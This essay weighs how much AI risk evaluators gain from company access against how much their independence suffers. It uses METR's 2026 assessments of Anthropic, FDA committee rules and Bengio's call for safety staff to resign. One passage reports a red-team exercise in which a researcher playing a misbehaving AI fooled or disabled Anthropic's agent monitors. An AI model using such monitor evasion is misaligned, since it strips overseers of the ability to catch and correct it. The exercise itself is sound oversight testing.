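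People who object to strict exclusion fear that it would leave the assessment of AI risk to experts whose knowledge of the models is out of date. Their opponents answer that outsiders who rely on a company's goodwill for access also have something to lose, because the company can withdraw that access. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 provides some evidence for both sides.

### What outsiders miss

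Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had greatly sped up the company's research but had not doubled its pace. METR read the private version, which expressed less certainty. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but its readers couldn't tell how close to two the estimate was.

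Researchers who see only released models can also be misled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that they could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard to believe. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's best estimate after eleven weeks of inside access was about 2 times.

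The gap between those figures roughly indicates how much access matters, though METR's estimate could itself be wrong. Mowshowitz adds that people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. A reader who discounted them because they owned shares would have been further from METR's figure than one who believed them. Distrusting conflicted experts can also mislead readers when only those experts have seen the evidence.

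Access also lets evaluators find specific faults. In March a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model and trying to evade the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find the same trick very hard. An outsider could not have found the weakness or learned why it was less serious than it seemed.

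### What stricter rules cost the drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has argued over the same trade-off for decades. Its advisory committees of outside experts vote on new drugs, and the agency usually follows their advice but doesn't have to. The FDA used to grant waivers freely to experts with conflicts. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that 28 percent of members and voting consultants had declared a conflict, but only about 1 percent had stepped aside.

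In a 2006 study of FDA drug advisory committees, excluding the conflicted members' votes changed no majority, which suggests that strict exclusion would have gained little. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's larger study found that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote in its favour, especially if they had served on its advisory boards. The ties that predicted votes were therefore mainly ones that a narrow rule could cover.

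In 2007, Congress required the FDA to reduce its use of conflict-of-interest waivers each year until 2012. The agency also generally barred experts with more than $50,000 in financial interests in a decision from taking part. Officials and companies complained that seats were staying empty because qualified people had conflicts, and in 2012 Congress dropped the cap on waivers.

The evidence for that complaint is mixed. In *Science* in 2013, Susan Wood and Jillian Mador pointed out that the FDA had used far fewer waivers than the cap allowed, so the cap can't have kept the seats empty. The agency's own $50,000 limit, slow recruitment or experts' dislike of the paperwork might have. In 2008, the US government's audit office had suggested that the FDA could find more candidates by looking harder, for example among retired experts and statisticians.

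Empty seats are also a poor measure of lost expertise, because a committee can fill a seat with someone who knows less. Consultants working for the FDA found in 2007 that members who needed waivers scored higher on average on measures such as publications. They couldn't establish whether the agency would have found equally expert people without conflicts. Publications are a crude measure, since companies seek out prominent researchers, who aren't necessarily better judges of a drug trial.

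Even if the FDA lost little by excluding experts with conflicts of interest, an AI panel might lose more. A company that wants to sell a drug must give its trial data to the FDA, whose staff analyse the data and brief the advisory committee. A statistician who has never worked for a drug company can therefore see the evidence that matters. No American law requires that a panel of outsiders get equivalent data on an AI model. If AI companies had to hand over that data, the panel would lose far less by excluding their employees.

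### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For now, outsiders get access to AI companies' internal information by agreement with the companies. METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic went deeper than any earlier one with published terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

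METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It had other funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August. Access to Anthropic was harder to replace than money. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR worked entirely from records and interviews, without asking to try the unreleased models itself, so it might not have noticed if Anthropic had left something out.

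Anthropic's redactions left METR's main conclusions about risk in place but removed most of the evidence behind them. METR saw but couldn't describe key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Those gaps matter because the public evidence is weak on its own. METR estimates from test scores that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the METR team settled on about two partly because of evidence that readers can't see, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on the team's judgement more than METR would like.

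Anthropic says the redacted details could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and it is a safety argument as well as a commercial one for anyone who fears a race between AI companies. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic, which benefits from secrecy, decided which details were too dangerous to publish, and nobody outside the company reviewed those decisions.

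Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But the check would have shown how much the company devotes to safety in practice, which the public still doesn't know.

### What METR gave up to stay welcome

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested their models in March, gave each company a private report, and let the companies redact claims before it wrote the public version. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises the terms. The companies saw a draft about a week before publication but had no right to approve the final text. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before publication, and METR would then have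 treated it as if it had never taken part.

Letting companies withdraw without being named can bias a report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose five companies agree to take part and the one with the worst results withdraws. Readers see four fairly good results and don't know there was a fifth company. Drug companies created a similar problem by leaving unfavourable trials unpublished, and a public register of trials was part of the answer. A public list of the companies that agreed to take part would likewise let readers see which ones had withdrawn.

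METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is open about how METR's relationships with the companies affected the work. METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. According to a reader who commented on the report, METR also admitted in a footnote that it set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and held back some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must show assessors and the public.

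A comparison between companies is one of the most useful things an assessor could give a legislator or a customer. METR left this comparison out because it needed all four companies to take part again, though nobody had paid or threatened it. None of the usual rules on donations and shares would have caught this conflict of interest.

METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reporting despite needing access. When it reviewed part of the company's February risk report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's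 early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would not have written these reports, but they can't show what METR chose to leave out. METR noted in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

The terms have varied a good deal within a single year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on four companies, May | Internal models and company information | Redact claims or leave silently, but not approve the final text | METR avoided comparing companies |
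| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Redact any part or veto publication | No redactions, and only minor changes |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but removed nothing from it. The company removed the most from the November assessment, for which METR had seen far more. Three cases can't prove a pattern, but they suggest that companies redact more when evaluators learn more. If so, deeper access will give the public better conclusions but less of the evidence for them.

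Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that having auditors review secret evidence is a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims that an auditor could mark true or false. The public can trust an auditor who applies a known test to secret data in a mature field, but the tests for AI risk are still in dispute, and other researchers need to see the evidence to improve them. The essay gives only Cotra's personal view, but Cotra works at METR, which depends on this kind of confidential review.

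### Whether safety staff should leave

Many of the people who know most about the newest models are safety researchers at the companies that build them. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio asked these researchers to leave. Bengio (2026) argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that a careful company must win because a careless rival or China would otherwise get there first. He thinks no company is ready to build such systems safely.

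Bengio also says that for years he played down the danger because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, which he calls motivated reasoning. This bias didn't depend on owning company shares, so a pay rule wouldn't cure it. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, on colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and hoped only to make their own part of it safer.

Bengio himself concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. An insider who leaves loses access to both, and what they remember soon goes out of date.

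Another reply is that if the most worried staff resign, the company may replace them with people who worry less. Its executives will then hear more reassuring advice even though nobody has changed their mind. Bengio could answer that losing skilled people would slow the company down. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speed-up, which gives that answer some support. But losing safety researchers may slow the company less than losing other staff would.

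The reply I would give most weight is that the public needs witnesses. 

METR's assessment depended on staff who were willing to explain what the data meant, and it would have been worse if only contented staff had stayed. Employees can also speak out without leaving. Fortune (2026) reports that two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon's warning. But anyone can use this argument for working inside an AI company to justify a well-paid job, and nobody can check whether a particular researcher does more good inside than outside.

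Bengio has a stake in the question as well. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and his essay invites readers to join such efforts. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. He states this interest openly, and it doesn't make him wrong, but because he is recruiting, his advice to resign deserves as much scrutiny as an employer's advice to stay.

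A researcher can also leave a company and keep working on AI risk. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and was about to join METR, according to *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Such a move gives an evaluator someone who knows how a frontier company works and no longer draws a salary from it. If enough researchers did the same, independence would mean giving up much less expertise.

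### Ways to keep the knowledge without the vote

Between full participation and exclusion lie several arrangements that use what insiders know but leave the judgement to someone else.

#### Evidence without a vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, separates providing expertise from making the evaluation more strictly than the American heart associations do. When it assesses whether a substance causes cancer, it can invite a specialist who has a conflict of interest to answer questions. But the specialist can't chair a meeting, draft the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the evaluation.

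A panel on AI risk could treat company researchers in the same way. The researchers would explain how a model was trained and what the internal tests found, in writing where possible, and leave before the panel discussed its conclusion. This limits their chance to persuade the members who vote. It doesn't ensure they speak freely, because an employee who testifies for the company might say only what its lawyers have cleared. Private interviews like METR's are better for getting candid answers, provided the evaluator doesn't tell the company who said what.

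#### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between a company and a body that judges it. Its drawbacks depend on the direction of the move. Someone who goes from Anthropic to an evaluator brings knowledge that quickly becomes outdated. On METR's figures, a year of current progress equals nearly two years at the earlier rate, so a one-year wait would waste much of what the evaluator hoped to gain. The evaluator would lose less by requiring the recruit to sell any shares and stay away from their old team's work.

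Requiring evaluators to wait after an assessment before they take money or a job from the company doesn't waste their expertise, because they have already done the work. In 2018 *Science* traced payments to 107 doctors who had voted on drugs at FDA committees, and found that 40 had later received more than $10,000 in income or research money from the drugs' makers or their competitors. A declaration made before a vote can't list payments that come afterwards. US accounting rules impose a similar wait by barring a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

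An evaluator could make its staff promise not to join a company for a year after assessing it. Some good candidates would refuse these terms because AI companies pay far more than nonprofits, and the evaluator might have to offer higher salaries to compensate.

#### Access guaranteed by law

With a legal right of access, evaluators would not have to stay on good terms with AI developers to keep their access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such a right at American nuclear power plants and keeps its own inspectors at each one. The operator can't refuse them entry, even if it dislikes their reports. Inspectors may not own shares in the operator and can stay at one plant for at most seven years.

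The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office, which would carry out much of that work. How well these evaluations work will depend on whether the Commission requests internal data of the kind METR saw, or only access to a finished model.

Elected bodies have begun to test how far their powers reach. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that grounds for not publishing material don't justify withholding it from a committee.

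Byrne is right about that distinction. Anthropic has already shown the evidence to METR in confidence, so it evidently trusts some outsiders to keep a secret. It could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians would leak more than an evaluator, and a secure reading room might address that concern. Commons committees can demand documents but have little power to punish a refusal. The US Congress has more power to do so, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic.

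#### Public evaluators

Governments could also employ the evaluators. Public staff don't need donations, and a law could give them access that no company can withdraw. The main difficulty is getting people who can understand the newest models to work for a civil service salary. Governments can get some expertise from outside, as the UK's AI Security Institute does by working with METR, but they then rely on an evaluator whose knowledge comes partly from access that companies grant voluntarily.

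Legal access doesn't guarantee tough inspection. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners inside the largest banks with full legal access to their books. A 2009 review for the New York Fed by the finance professor David Beim found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. The examiners had no shares to protect and couldn't lose their access, but they worked beside the bankers every day. Rotating evaluators and using a separate review team would help reduce this deference, whoever employs the evaluators.

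### How to measure the trade-off

Nobody knows how much accuracy strict independence would cost in AI, but several tests could show it.

The simplest way to measure how much expertise and access independent experts give up is to compare forecasts. Three groups would answer the same questions about the coming year: independent experts who use only public information, embedded evaluators, and company employees. The questions would need clear answers, such as how a company's next model will score on a particular test or whether its agents will get past a named safeguard. If the evaluators did much better than the independent experts, that would suggest access matters a great deal. If the employees did no better than the evaluators, excluding employees from the final judgement would sacrifice little expertise. The evaluators and employees would have to seal their forecasts, since these could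 reveal secrets or move share prices.

Another test would measure how much redaction affects researchers' judgments. Anthropic could ask two matched groups of researchers to assess its rate of progress, giving one group METR's full report and the other the published version. Assigning the versions at random would keep the more trusting researchers from ending up in one group. If both groups reached similar estimates with similar confidence, the redactions would matter less than critics fear. If the full report led to very different conclusions, the public would at least know how much it is missing.

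The influence of access is harder to test, because it works through what evaluators leave out. Companies and evaluators could publish every request, refusal, early exit and decision not to renew. After a few dozen assessments, anyone could check whether companies invite harsh evaluators back as often as lenient ones. Evaluators could also write their conclusions before negotiating redactions and give a sealed copy to a third party. Comparing that copy with the published text would show whether they had softened their conclusions.

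A last test, based on the experience of the drug committees, would need no cooperation from AI companies. A new panel on AI risk could first recruit under a strict conflict-of-interest rule and record how many suitable candidates it had to turn away. Reviewers who didn't know the candidates' employers or funding would then rate the expertise of both the accepted and the rejected candidates. The FDA argued for years about empty seats without good figures like these. A panel that collected them from the start would know by its first meeting how much expertise it had lost to the rule.
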